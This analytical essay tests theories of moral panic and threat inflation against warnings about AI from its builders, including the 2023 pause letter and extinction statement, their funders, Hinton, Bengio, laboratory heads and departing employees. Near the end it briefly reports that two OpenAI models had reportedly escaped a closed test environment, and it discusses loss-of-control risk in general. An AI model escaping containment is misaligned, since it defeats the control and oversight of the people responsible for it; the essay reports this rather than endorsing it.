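# When AI's builders warn about AI: a test for theories of panic and for the charge of disguised marketing

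## Who theories of panic and threat inflation expect to raise the alarm

Sociologists write about moral panic, technology policy writers about technopanic, and foreign policy scholars about threat inflation. All three terms describe public alarm that exceeds the danger behind it. Scholars who use them also have views on who starts the alarm and what those people gain from it. They usually point to campaigners, newspapers, officials, anxious parents and firms that want to hurt a rival. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an awkward case because, since 2023, some of the loudest warnings about it have come from its builders, meaning the people and companies that have made advanced AI or directed its making. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the neural networks inside current systems, and the heads of the leading laboratories, several of whom signed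 a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The theories may be incomplete, or the warnings may be a kind of advertising, or "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that restates a technology's sales claims as dangers. To judge either possibility, we first need to know where scholars of panic think alarm comes from, and they agree on this less than the casual use of "moral panic" suggests.

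### Five terms

A moral panic is a period of public alarm, out of proportion to the harm, about a group or condition that people portray as a threat to society's values. *Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2009) collects many cases, and the "white slave" scare is one of the clearest. Early in the twentieth century, American newspapers ran stories about Asian conspirators who kidnapped small-town women and forced them into prostitution, though nobody produced a single real case during the scare. Congress responded by passing the Mann Act in 1910, which made it a crime to help or entice a woman to cross state lines for prostitution.

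A folk devil is the person or group people blame for the threat in a moral panic. In the white slave scare it was the Chinese immigrant, whom the novelist Sax Rohmer personified from 1913 in the character Dr Fu Manchu.

A moral entrepreneur is a person or group that campaigns for the public to see some behaviour as a threat and for the authorities to suppress it. Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who worked with young offenders, told a psychiatric convention in 1948 that comic books caused juvenile delinquency, and he repeated the charge in 1954 in a book and before a Senate subcommittee. He doesn't quite fit the definition, because he opposed legal bans. But Canada banned crime comics, and some towns burned comics in public.

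Senator Estes Kefauver asked Bill Gaines, who ran the horror comics publisher EC, whether a cover with a severed head was in good taste. Gaines replied that it was, for a horror comic. In a moral panic, the maker usually defends the product like this while others attack it.

A technopanic is intense public and political alarm about a new technology, which the theory holds to be excessive. Thierer (2012), then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, discusses technopanics at length in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, which he wrote to argue against precautionary regulation of the internet. One of his examples is the American scare over online pornography in 1995. *Time* magazine ran a cover story that relied on a study by Martin Rimm of Carnegie Mellon University, who reported that 83.5%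 of images online were pornographic. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but members of Congress had already quoted its figures, and Congress went on to pass a law against indecent material online.

The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to stir up concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". A history of the practice from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, adopts their definition and gives the "missile gap" as an example. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy told voters that the Soviet Union had moved ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was ahead. Because the definition requires elites, a scare that ordinary people start by themselves cannot count as threat inflation, though it can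 count as a moral panic.

### Cohen's sequence and the people in it

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave moral panic its classic form in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to seaside skirmishes between two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, breaks Cohen's opening statement into six steps, which run roughly as follows:

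1. A condition, an episode, a person or a group comes to count as a threat to society's values and interests.
2. The mass media present it in a stylised and stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians and "other right-thinking people" man the moral barricades.
4. "Socially accredited experts" announce their diagnoses and remedies.
5. People find ways to cope or, more often, fall back on old ones.
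6. The condition disappears, sinks out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

Cohen distrusted sequential models and did not think that every panic must go through all six steps. In his first step, something "emerges to become defined" as a threat, and Cohen leaves open who defines it.

Cohen fills the gap with four sets of agents. The first, and to him the most important, is the mass media. Early on, reporters exaggerate who did what, predict worse to come, and turn a word such as "Mod" into a sign of menace. He saw no conspiracy in this, since ordinary newsmaking favours whatever disrupts the social order. The second set is the moral entrepreneurs, whose motives and tactics interested him. The third is what he calls the societal control culture, made up of police, courts, and local and national politicians, who become alert to every new sign of the deviance and ask for harsher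 powers. The last is the public, in whose name all the others claim to act. Cohen interviewed members of the public and found that they could accept the media's images and doubt them at the same time.

Stuart Hall and colleagues applied the model to the British scare over "mugging" in 1972 and 1973, but in their account officials speak first. Journalists, who depend on police and judges for their news, then translate official statements into everyday language and present the result to officials as if it were public opinion. Even within one British tradition, theorists disagree somewhat about whether the press or the authorities start a panic.

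The theory allows for expert alarm, but Cohen's experts come in at the fourth step, after the newspapers and the bishops, and they diagnose other people's conduct. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) reproduces a passage in which Hall and his colleagues identify the experts as police chiefs, the judiciary, politicians and editors. The list does not include muggers, the people the alarm was about.

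### Three theories of where a panic starts

Goode and Ben-Yehuda recognise a moral panic by five criteria: concern about a group's behaviour, hostility towards that group, at least some consensus that the threat is real and the group is responsible, disproportion between the concern and the harm, and volatility, meaning that the scare erupts and subsides quickly. These criteria describe the alarm and its target but not who raised it. To explain that, Goode and Ben-Yehuda weigh three competing theories, which Critcher sets out.

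According to the grassroots theory, the alarm begins with widespread anxiety among ordinary people about some threat, real or imagined. Politicians and the press may pick up the fear, but they did not create it. People raise the alarm because they are afraid, and nobody has to profit. A rumour in the French city of Orléans in the late 1960s comes close to a pure case. Townspeople told one another that the staff of six dress shops, supposedly Jewish, drugged young women and shipped them to North Africa or the Middle East as prostitutes. As Goode and Ben-Yehuda tell it, the story spread even though the police did nothing about it and no mainstream institution vouched for it.

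According to the elite-engineered theory, a powerful group stirs up a panic over an issue it *knows* to be exaggerated, to draw attention away from social problems that it cannot or will not solve. A minister who honestly overrates a danger and frightens the country about it has not engineered a panic in this sense, even if the fear helps the government. Applying the theory therefore requires evidence of what the elite's members privately believed, not just evidence that they gained.

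Such evidence sometimes surfaces. In 1950 American officials drafted NSC 68, a National Security Council paper that described the Soviet threat in apocalyptic terms and called for a massive rise in military spending. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state who oversaw it, later explained that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", and that the case had to be "clearer than truth". General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, admitted years afterwards that his superiors had asked him in 1948 for a cable warning that war might come suddenly, although nothing in Moscow's posture pointed to one. The Cato Institute relies on both admissions. The fit with the theory is still imperfect, since Acheson wanted to win a policy and a budget, while the elite Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe wants a distraction. But the knowledge condition looks satisfied, which is rare.

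More often the accuser has to infer motives from who benefited. In 1955 and 1956 the authorities in Boise, Idaho, arrested a series of men on homosexual charges amid talk of a secret ring that preyed on a hundred boys. The journalist John Gerassi later claimed that a group of rich conservatives had launched the investigation to discredit a reformist City Hall. He may have been right about why the investigation began, but that alone would not show that the group thought the ring was imaginary.

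Goode and Ben-Yehuda regard elites as marginal. They put more weight on the interest-group theory, which holds that panics start in what they call "the middle rungs of power and status", among professional associations, police forces, religious bodies and campaign groups. People there feel moral issues most acutely. They may be sincere, but they also tend to gain money, powers or standing when the public comes to share their concern. In Critcher's summary, the most effective panics combine this middle-class agitation with grassroots feeling.

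The American campaign over missing children shows the mixture. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida in 1981, his parents became prominent activists, and the campaign claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year. The sociologist Joel Best found that medical professionals, social activists from feminists to the New Right, grassroots organisations and official agencies all pressed the issue. Congress set up a National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 1984. From 1985 the media attacked the numbers and attention fell away, but the Center remained, and Thierer picks up its story two decades later. He credits it with important work, but points out that its revenue grows with the threats it identifies and that it repeatedly valued the online trade in child pornography at $20 billion a year. The *Wall Street Journal* columnist Carl Bialik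 showed that the Center could produce no evidence for that figure.

### Officials, contractors and foreign enemies

Writers on threat inflation focus more on budgets than on morals. The Cato Institute history lists several groups with something to gain. Policymakers need public support for ambitious foreign policies. Agencies that Congress created to meet one danger want to outlive it. Colin Powell, recalling the collapse of the Soviet Union, said "We lost our best enemy at that time". Arms contractors profit and news organisations sell more papers when the country feels endangered, and politicians fear looking weak. Officials also have a defensive reason to warn loudly, because they lose little if they warn of an unlikely attack that never comes but take the blame if they stay quiet before a real one.

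People can inflate a threat without lying. The same history describes younger officials who absorbed their predecessors' exaggerations and came to believe them. Thrall and Cramer's book on the subject compares realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism as competing explanations, and the last two readily allow for people who inflate a threat because they misjudge it. Threat inflation is therefore a broader charge than elite engineering, because it can apply to sincere elites.

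The threat itself comes from somebody else, usually abroad, such as the Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein or terrorists. The nearest exception was unintended. Once in office, Kennedy kept his promise to build more missiles even after he learned from classified briefings that the United States was ahead, and Moscow responded with a rapid build-up. In that sense the men who inflated the threat helped to create it, though they were not warning about American missiles.

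### Thierer's six factors and the firms that profit from fear

Thierer lists six factors that contribute to alarm about technology in particular. They overlap, and he argues that they feed one another in "fear cycles" that can occur without a single culprit.

Two of them come down to unfamiliarity. Parents and policymakers worry about media that the young take up before they do, a tendency that David Finkelhor, who studies crimes against children, calls "juvenoia". Nostalgia for a supposedly simpler time, together with a general bias towards pessimism, makes any change look like decline. Thierer cites the psychologist Christopher Ferguson's observation that most critics of violent video games are over 35 and many admit that they have never played one. In later research, *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found, in the words of its subtitle, that personal experience with a new technology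 or social change "reduces the belief that it corrupts youth". *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some present worries about AI may subside with familiarity, as worries about portable cameras did. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of alarm, the people who know a technology best should be the calmest about it. This inference is limited, because corruption of the young is a much narrower fear than extinction.

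Thierer's next factor is that bad news sells. Fear attracts readers and listeners, and advocates know it. Another is elitism among academics and intellectuals, who in his view often look down on what the masses enjoy and gain prominence from warning about it. He cites the economist Thomas Sowell, who described crusades in which a far-sighted few demand that government curb the dangerous behaviour of the oblivious many. He adds the "third-person effect", W. Phillips Davison's 1983 hypothesis that people expect a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves. Davison remarked that censors rarely admit that the material they forbid has harmed them.

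The remaining factor, special interests and industry infighting, matters most for AI because here Thierer accepts that companies can raise the alarm. He describes three ways they profit from it.

One is to sell protection. When American politicians began to call social networks a playground for predators in 2005 and 2006, some vendors of age-verification software stoked the fear and lobbied lawmakers to make such software compulsory, at a time when others doubted that it worked. (Thierer brings in the economist Bruce Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers", an alliance of moralists and profiteers behind one regulation.)

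Another reason to raise the alarm is to seek public money. Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, also of the Mercatus Center, saw a "cyber-industrial complex" emerging around fears of digital attack, like the Cold War's military-industrial complex. It consists of firms and consultants whose government contracts grow as officials worry more. The computer scientist Stefan Savage told *The Economist* that the security industry sometimes plays "fast and loose" with its numbers for this reason.

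A firm can also raise the alarm about a rival. During the predator scare, MySpace was the leading social network and faced most of the political pressure. So it suggested that policymakers look harder at Facebook, and Facebook responded by directing attention back to MySpace. Google spent years urging governments to act against Microsoft before Microsoft did the same to Google. Thierer thinks such quarrels mostly backfire because suspicion spreads to the whole industry.

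In each of these examples, the company warns about someone else, whether predators, hackers or a competitor. One of Thierer's cybersecurity stories suggests that a builder's knowledge would normally calm people. In November 2011 a blogger reported that Russian hackers had broken into a water utility in Springfield, Illinois, and disabled a pump. A state intelligence centre issued a report, the *Washington Post* ran the story, and a congressman with a relevant bill before the House called it a wake-up call. Federal investigators then found there had been no attack. A contractor whose company had helped create the control system had logged in to check it while travelling in Russia, and the pump had failed for an unrelated mechanical reason.

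Thierer is a partisan in this debate, and readers may well doubt that all the fears he lists were overblown, such as those about online tracking and the location data that phones collect. He also defines threat inflation as rhetoric that is "empirically false" or at least far out of proportion. His list is more useful for showing who sounds alarms than for telling which alarms are false.

The literature has one precedent for makers who want alarm about their own product. Garland cites work by Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton on the producers of acid house records, who did their utmost to provoke a moral panic over the drug Ecstasy at raves because outrage meant free publicity. This is the closest the older theory comes to the charge that AI companies' warnings are disguised marketing. But the record producers hoped newspapers would denounce the raves and did not publicly do so themselves.

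In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben describes academic researchers as outsiders who come in after the alarm is raised, when society asks them to study the new technology and ease public fears. They have no theory that carries over from radio to smartphones, so they start afresh each time, and their slow answers help keep the cycle of panic going.

| Theory | Who raises the alarm | Relation to the threat | Expected gain |
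|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's sequence | The press, then moral entrepreneurs, officials and accredited experts | They report, condemn or diagnose other people's conduct | News, stronger laws, a reaffirmed moral order |
| Grassroots theory | Ordinary people | They feel exposed to it | None needed |
| Elite-engineered theory | A powerful group that knows the issue is exaggerated | It plays up a danger that it does not itself believe in | Distraction from problems it has failed to solve |
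| Interest-group theory | Professions, police, religious bodies, campaigners | They claim a duty to deal with it | Money, powers, standing |
| Threat inflation | Policymakers, agencies, contractors, news media | They face an outside enemy or profit from defence against it | Budgets, support for a policy, sales, protection from blame |
| Thierer's social factors | Parents, nostalgic critics, media, academics | They stand outside the technology and often do not use it | Attention, prestige, control over what others do |
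| Thierer's corporate roles | Sellers of protection, contractors, competitors | They sell the remedy or a rival product | Sales, public contracts, burdens on a competitor |
| *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* | The public and politicians; researchers follow | Researchers study it from outside | Reassurance, research funding |

### What exactly would be anomalous

In the table's third column, the alarm-raiser is a bystander, a possible victim, a guardian or a competitor. If AI is an anomaly, it is because the person raising the alarm also makes the threat. In Cohen's terms, the moral entrepreneur is also the folk devil. Sowell's crusading few want government to restrain the many, whereas here some of the few are asking for restraint on their own work.

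The theories can explain much of what seems surprising about the AI warnings. Experts sound alarms in Cohen's fourth step, elites do so in every case of threat inflation, and companies do so in three of Thierer's examples. A laboratory head who warns that a hostile state or a careless competitor will misuse AI is behaving much as MySpace did, and the theories can easily explain that case. Only a warning that covers the speaker's own systems, or the line of research the speaker helped to found, is hard for them to explain.

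The difficulty is more serious for some theories than for others. It is most serious for accounts that rest on unfamiliarity, since nobody can plausibly say that Hinton fears neural networks because he did not grow up with them. The grassroots theory does not apply to such a case, at least as an explanation of where the alarm began. The interest-group theory could explain it if the builders gain more from alarm than they lose by calling their own product dangerous. The elite-engineered theory could too, but only with evidence that the builders privately think the danger is smaller than they say.

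Evidence that people gain from an alarm is different from evidence that they disbelieve it, but the word "panic" tends to blur the two. An alarm's origin, motive and proportion are separate questions. The public record usually shows who raised the alarm. Those people can be sincere and also benefit from it, as in the campaign for missing children. Whether the alarm is exaggerated depends on the size of the danger, which information about the speaker cannot settle.

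Past scares show almost every combination of answers to the three questions. Goode and Ben-Yehuda treat methamphetamine as a harmful drug about which the media made inflated claims, and *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* describes panics in general as episodes in which people exaggerate real threats. Acheson exaggerated the threat from a rival that did have nuclear weapons. The Cato history scorns alarmists but concedes that Europe underestimated Hitler, with grave consequences.

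Proportion is also the hardest of the three to judge. Goode and Ben-Yehuda define it by comparison with "objective harm", which an investigator can at least try to count for street robberies or missing children. Garland warns that even there the extent of a problem is open to dispute and never simply "revealed". A catastrophe that has not happened has caused no harm to count. Hindsight does not always settle the matter either, because a warning that gets a fault repaired in time will also look exaggerated afterwards. Goode and Ben-Yehuda include the Y2K problem, many experts' prediction that computers would fail at the turn of the year 2000, among their overblown fears because the failures were minor and scattered, but programmers had spent years fixing the code.

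## The builders' warnings since 2023, and what each speaker had at stake

People who work on AI and warn about it are usually called "insiders", but they stand to lose very different things. A retired professor whose ideas are used in every current system has no product to sell. A researcher employed by a laboratory has a salary and often shares, and may lose some of that by resigning. A laboratory head answers to investors and watches rivals, and a company can also publish a warning under its own name. The theories explain alarm mostly by what people gain from it, so we can test them against the record since 2023 only if we know what each speaker had at stake and what they asked for.

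### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed, and DP Tribune soon put the count above 2,000. The signers included Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

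Few people at the leading laboratories signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Hinton still worked for Google and was refraining from criticizing any company (Meyer 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*).

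A pause hurts the leader of a race more than its competitors. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with it, and in July 2023 he announced a competing laboratory, xAI. A six-month pause would have helped a newcomer catch up, so his signature looks a little like an attempt to slow a rival. But he had warned about AI for years before he had a rival to catch up with, and he may well have signed both out of concern and to gain time. The competitive motive doesn't explain Bengio's signature, because he had no competing model.

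The signatories also had different fears. Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, interviewed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who signed because he worried about lost jobs and about companies taking people's data without consent. He thinks the idea that AI will wipe out humanity has little basis in science. The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critical paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who objected that the letter spread "AI hype".

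### The extinction statement of May 2023

The next text asked for much less, and more powerful people signed it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement of 22 words. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks on that level such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that even the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

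In the preamble that still heads the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Common knowledge here means that everyone who worries knows that the others worry too, and knows that the others know this. Researchers have less reason to fear ridicule when Hinton's name is at the top of a public list.

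The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, who later told Canadian parliamentarians that he had initiated it. He learned about deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, from Hinton's online lectures in 2012, then studied under Bengio. He was already afraid that AI could cause human extinction and hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be. By his account, almost nobody had thought about it, and researchers feared that raising the subject would hurt their careers. He kept raising it for over a decade. If he remembers this correctly, he was alarmed years before Hinton and Bengio were, and accounts that credit AI's founders with sounding the alarm omit the less famous people who had been trying to persuade them.

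Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. As a campaigner, Hendrycks had an obvious reason to say that people who had kept quiet agreed with him, but Hinton's behaviour that spring at least fits the description.

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed. The Future of Life Institute also helped. In late May its president, Max Tegmark, emailed Brena under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", writing that he wanted to "mainstream and legitimize" debate about the worst risks. Brena declined, partly because the comparison with pandemics struck him as manipulative so soon after COVID-19. The organisers said in the Center for AI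 Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that they had verified each signatory by email or personal contact.

More than 350 people had signed by the first day. They included the chief executives of three leading laboratories (Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and executives from Microsoft and Google. Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, who worked on every version of OpenAI's GPT models, also signed. The organisers recruited well beyond computing too, adding professors of climate science and nuclear technology, a former president of Estonia, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it might face this problem in time.

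The organisers sort the names on the website into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei are in the first group with Hinton, while Altman is in the second with Bill Gates. The grouping is a reasonable guide to expertise but not to motives, since it puts Hinton, a professor emeritus, with two men who run companies that sell AI.

Some prominent researchers did not sign, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. The organisers pointed out that no leader from Meta had signed. In June LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Fortune (2023) reported. He agreed that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought it would take many years and that experts could be trusted to keep them safe. His employer also had money in AI, so anyone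 who discounts Altman's alarm because of his company's financial stake should discount LeCun's calm too.

Musk and Wozniak, the best-known names on the March letter, did not sign the statement either, though two co-founders of xAI did. In a post reproduced in PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*, Bender called the statement "a wall of shame" and said that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI.

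The sentence contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, no account of when or how AI might cause it, and no request for a law, a pause or a change in anyone's conduct. Hendrycks said this was deliberate, because he wanted to unite people who disagreed about the details and a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Meyer thought the vagueness attracted Altman and the Anthropic signatories because it let them talk up the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. Both may be right. An organiser who wants as many names as possible will write a sentence that commits nobody to anything, so a laboratory head's signature is little evidence of what he would give up.

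A signature does not always show what the signatory believes. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and agreed that AI deserved a similar effort. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction'", he wrote. Nobody knows how many other signatories read the statement as he did. The headlines surprised him, but the organisers' own press release carried the line "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That is a claim about the size of the danger, while the signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority.

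Meyer also thought the statement was likely to feed "a moral panic" about AI's supposed existential threat, using the term that the theories would predict. If so, some of the people raising the alarm own the technology they are warning about.

### The organisers and their funders

Advocacy groups ran both campaigns of 2023, so ordinary moral entrepreneurs were involved from the start, and they had money. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists a $5.16 million grant to the center in November 2022 from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.43 million in February 2023, mostly for a fellowship for philosophers, according to *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023), published by the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Good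 Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists a further $4.03 million in April, the month before the statement. The three grants total about $10.6 million in six months.

Brownell describes the result as a coordinated and well-funded effort to convince lawmakers and the public that AI threatens humanity's existence. She says Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Life Institute and had given $30 million to OpenAI. Musk was another major donor to the Institute. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, replied that it had taken no money from Open Philanthropy since 2020. He said it had circulated the Center for AI Safety's statement because the two groups shared a goal.

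The organisers fit Goode and Ben-Yehuda's interest-group theory because they can be sincere and still gain staff and influence as public concern grows. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that the abundance of such funding had probably influenced some junior academics moving into the field.

But the money explains the campaign better than it explains why famous people signed the statement. Neither Hinton nor the head of a laboratory needed a share of a nonprofit's budget. The grants were for general support or fellowships, and nothing in them suggests that a funder commissioned the statement. Open Philanthropy also began to withdraw soon afterwards. In October 2023 it recommended a final $1.87 million to cover roughly one more year, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) describes as an "exit grant". That would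 be odd timing for a funder that was paying to raise alarm, because the statement had just raised a great deal of it.

In January 2026, Good Ventures gave $700,000 to support Hinton's advocacy, as the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced. The money helps him choose the events and conversations where he can do the most for AI safety. The gift is relevant to why he continues to warn about AI, but it can't explain why he began almost three years earlier.

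Krueger is both an accredited expert and a moral entrepreneur, roles that Cohen's sequence assigns to separate groups of people. He is an AI researcher who started the best-known statement of alarm, and by January 2026 he was also the founding chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI's risks (Krueger, 2026).

### Hinton, Bengio and the pioneers who disagreed

Hinton sold his neural network company, DNNresearch, to Google in 2013 and then worked there part-time for a decade. He left in the spring of 2023, when Google said that he had retired. WHDH reported that he wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". Fast Company Middle East quotes him as saying that he couldn't do this while Google paid him. He also thought his praise of Google would be more believable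 once he had left.

He used to think that general AI, meaning systems about as capable as people in all areas, was decades away, but had come to think it was closer. He also feared that nobody could stop bad actors from misusing the technology. In a later interview with Fortune (2025), he said this danger was already here in fake videos and cyberattacks, and he distinguished it from "the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor". Only his warning about AI itself is hard for theories of panic to explain.

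Hinton gave up little by leaving Google. He lost a part-time salary near the end of a long career, and he had been paid for his company ten years before. He also stayed involved in the AI business. A year later he was backing CuspAI, a start-up that hoped to use AI for carbon capture, according to Hogg (2024), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ quit Google a year ago*. He joined it as a board adviser, which gave him a reason to want AI to have a good name. If the role biased him at all, it should have made him less alarming. He also had to say something unwelcome about his life's work. "I console myself with the normal excuse", he told the *New York Times*, namely that somebody else would have done it.

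Some former colleagues were angry that he had waited so long. They told reporters that he had said nothing when Google's AI ethics researchers lost their jobs after they published a paper on harm to marginalised groups, or when staff walked out over the company's contracts with the Department of Defense. Their complaint is about which harms he considers worth a resignation, and it gives no reason to think he was insincere about this one.

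Bengio remained a professor at the University of Montreal and had no laboratory job to leave. In a blog post, he described a book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as a turning point in his awareness that people might lose control of AI more capable than they are. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, then led him to think that human-level AI might arrive much sooner than he had assumed. In an interview in the spring of 2023, he said he felt "lost".

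Bengio actively recruited others. He asked Richard Sutton, another pioneer, to sign the March letter, and in a public debate in June he and Tegmark argued that AI research posed an existential threat. In October he and Hinton signed "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", an open letter on AI's promise and dangers. Bengio told Brownell that he had no affiliation with the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety. His new role brought him influence, and he soon became chair of an international study of AI's risks, but it also made some old colleagues think less of him.

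Sutton was one of them. He refused to sign the March letter, and he thinks nobody asked him about the May statement because everyone knew his answer. He had read Tegmark and others who warn about AI and found their scenarios implausible. He told Brownell he was "extremely disappointed" in Hinton and Bengio, who in his opinion had joined "the side of fear" without offering worthwhile arguments. Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton, signed the May statement.

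So familiarity with the technology does not determine whether someone fears it. Hinton, Bengio and Barto signed the May statement, but LeCun and Sutton, who also helped build AI, are not afraid of it. None of the five ran a company that sold AI systems when they took sides, though LeCun worked for one.

### Laboratory heads and their companies

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had far more to protect than the professors. In the weeks before the May statement, all three met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that the risks were serious enough to justify government intervention. Roose found it unusual that they argued for tighter rules on a technology that many of them were "furiously racing to build" before their competitors.

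OpenAI came close to issuing a warning as a company. In a blog post that month, Altman and two other executives proposed more cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research on language models, and an international organisation like the one that monitors nuclear energy. Altman also supported licences for the makers of the largest models. A licence can restrain the company that proposes it or keep smaller companies out, and the public statements of 2023 don't show which effect he intended. Neither the statement nor the post required any laboratory to slow down.

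In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who lead companies that the ban would restrict, did not.

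All five had agreed in 2023 that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the world's attention. Only the two without a laboratory signed the later text, which demanded a ban that would have stopped the laboratories' main project. Self-interest would explain why the other three did not sign, but so would an honest belief that a ban could not work or would let someone more reckless take the lead. Their absence shows only that their concern about extinction did not extend to support for this particular ban.

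The builders have attached numbers to their fears, but the numbers do not all measure the same thing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives Hinton's estimate as a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Amodei's figure is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include many outcomes short of extinction. Musk has gone as high as 20%. Treating all of these as estimates of extinction risk makes the builders sound more unanimous than they are.

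### Employees who left and employees who stayed

Employees face the largest personal risks. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity and asked people who left to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the press reported the arrangement in May, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. It released most former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo did not lose his equity.

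He and twelve other current and former employees then published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter. The employees mentioned extinction among the possible dangers, but their requests were practical. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

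By June the threat to OpenAI equity had mostly gone, so not all thirteen signatories risked a fortune by signing the letter. Those still at OpenAI risked their jobs, which is presumably why they stayed anonymous. Kokotajlo's refusal in April is much stronger evidence of sincerity than any signature on the letter.

Some of those who resigned stayed in the industry. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, quit and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he was working at Anthropic. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month and soon founded his own laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. Both men gave up senior posts but could expect well-paid work in the same field, and a warning about OpenAI did no harm to Leike's next employer. In Thierer's terms, Leike moved from one competitor to another, though nothing suggests that this was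 why he spoke.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they were responding to a report that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and employees risk little by signing a letter that their superiors have also signed. The letter also asked more of the government than of the signatories' own companies, though the government could use such tools on those companies.

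Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation in September 2026 in a post on X that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity vested. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion, so leaving then was expensive. As far as the reports show, he had no rival laboratory to promote.

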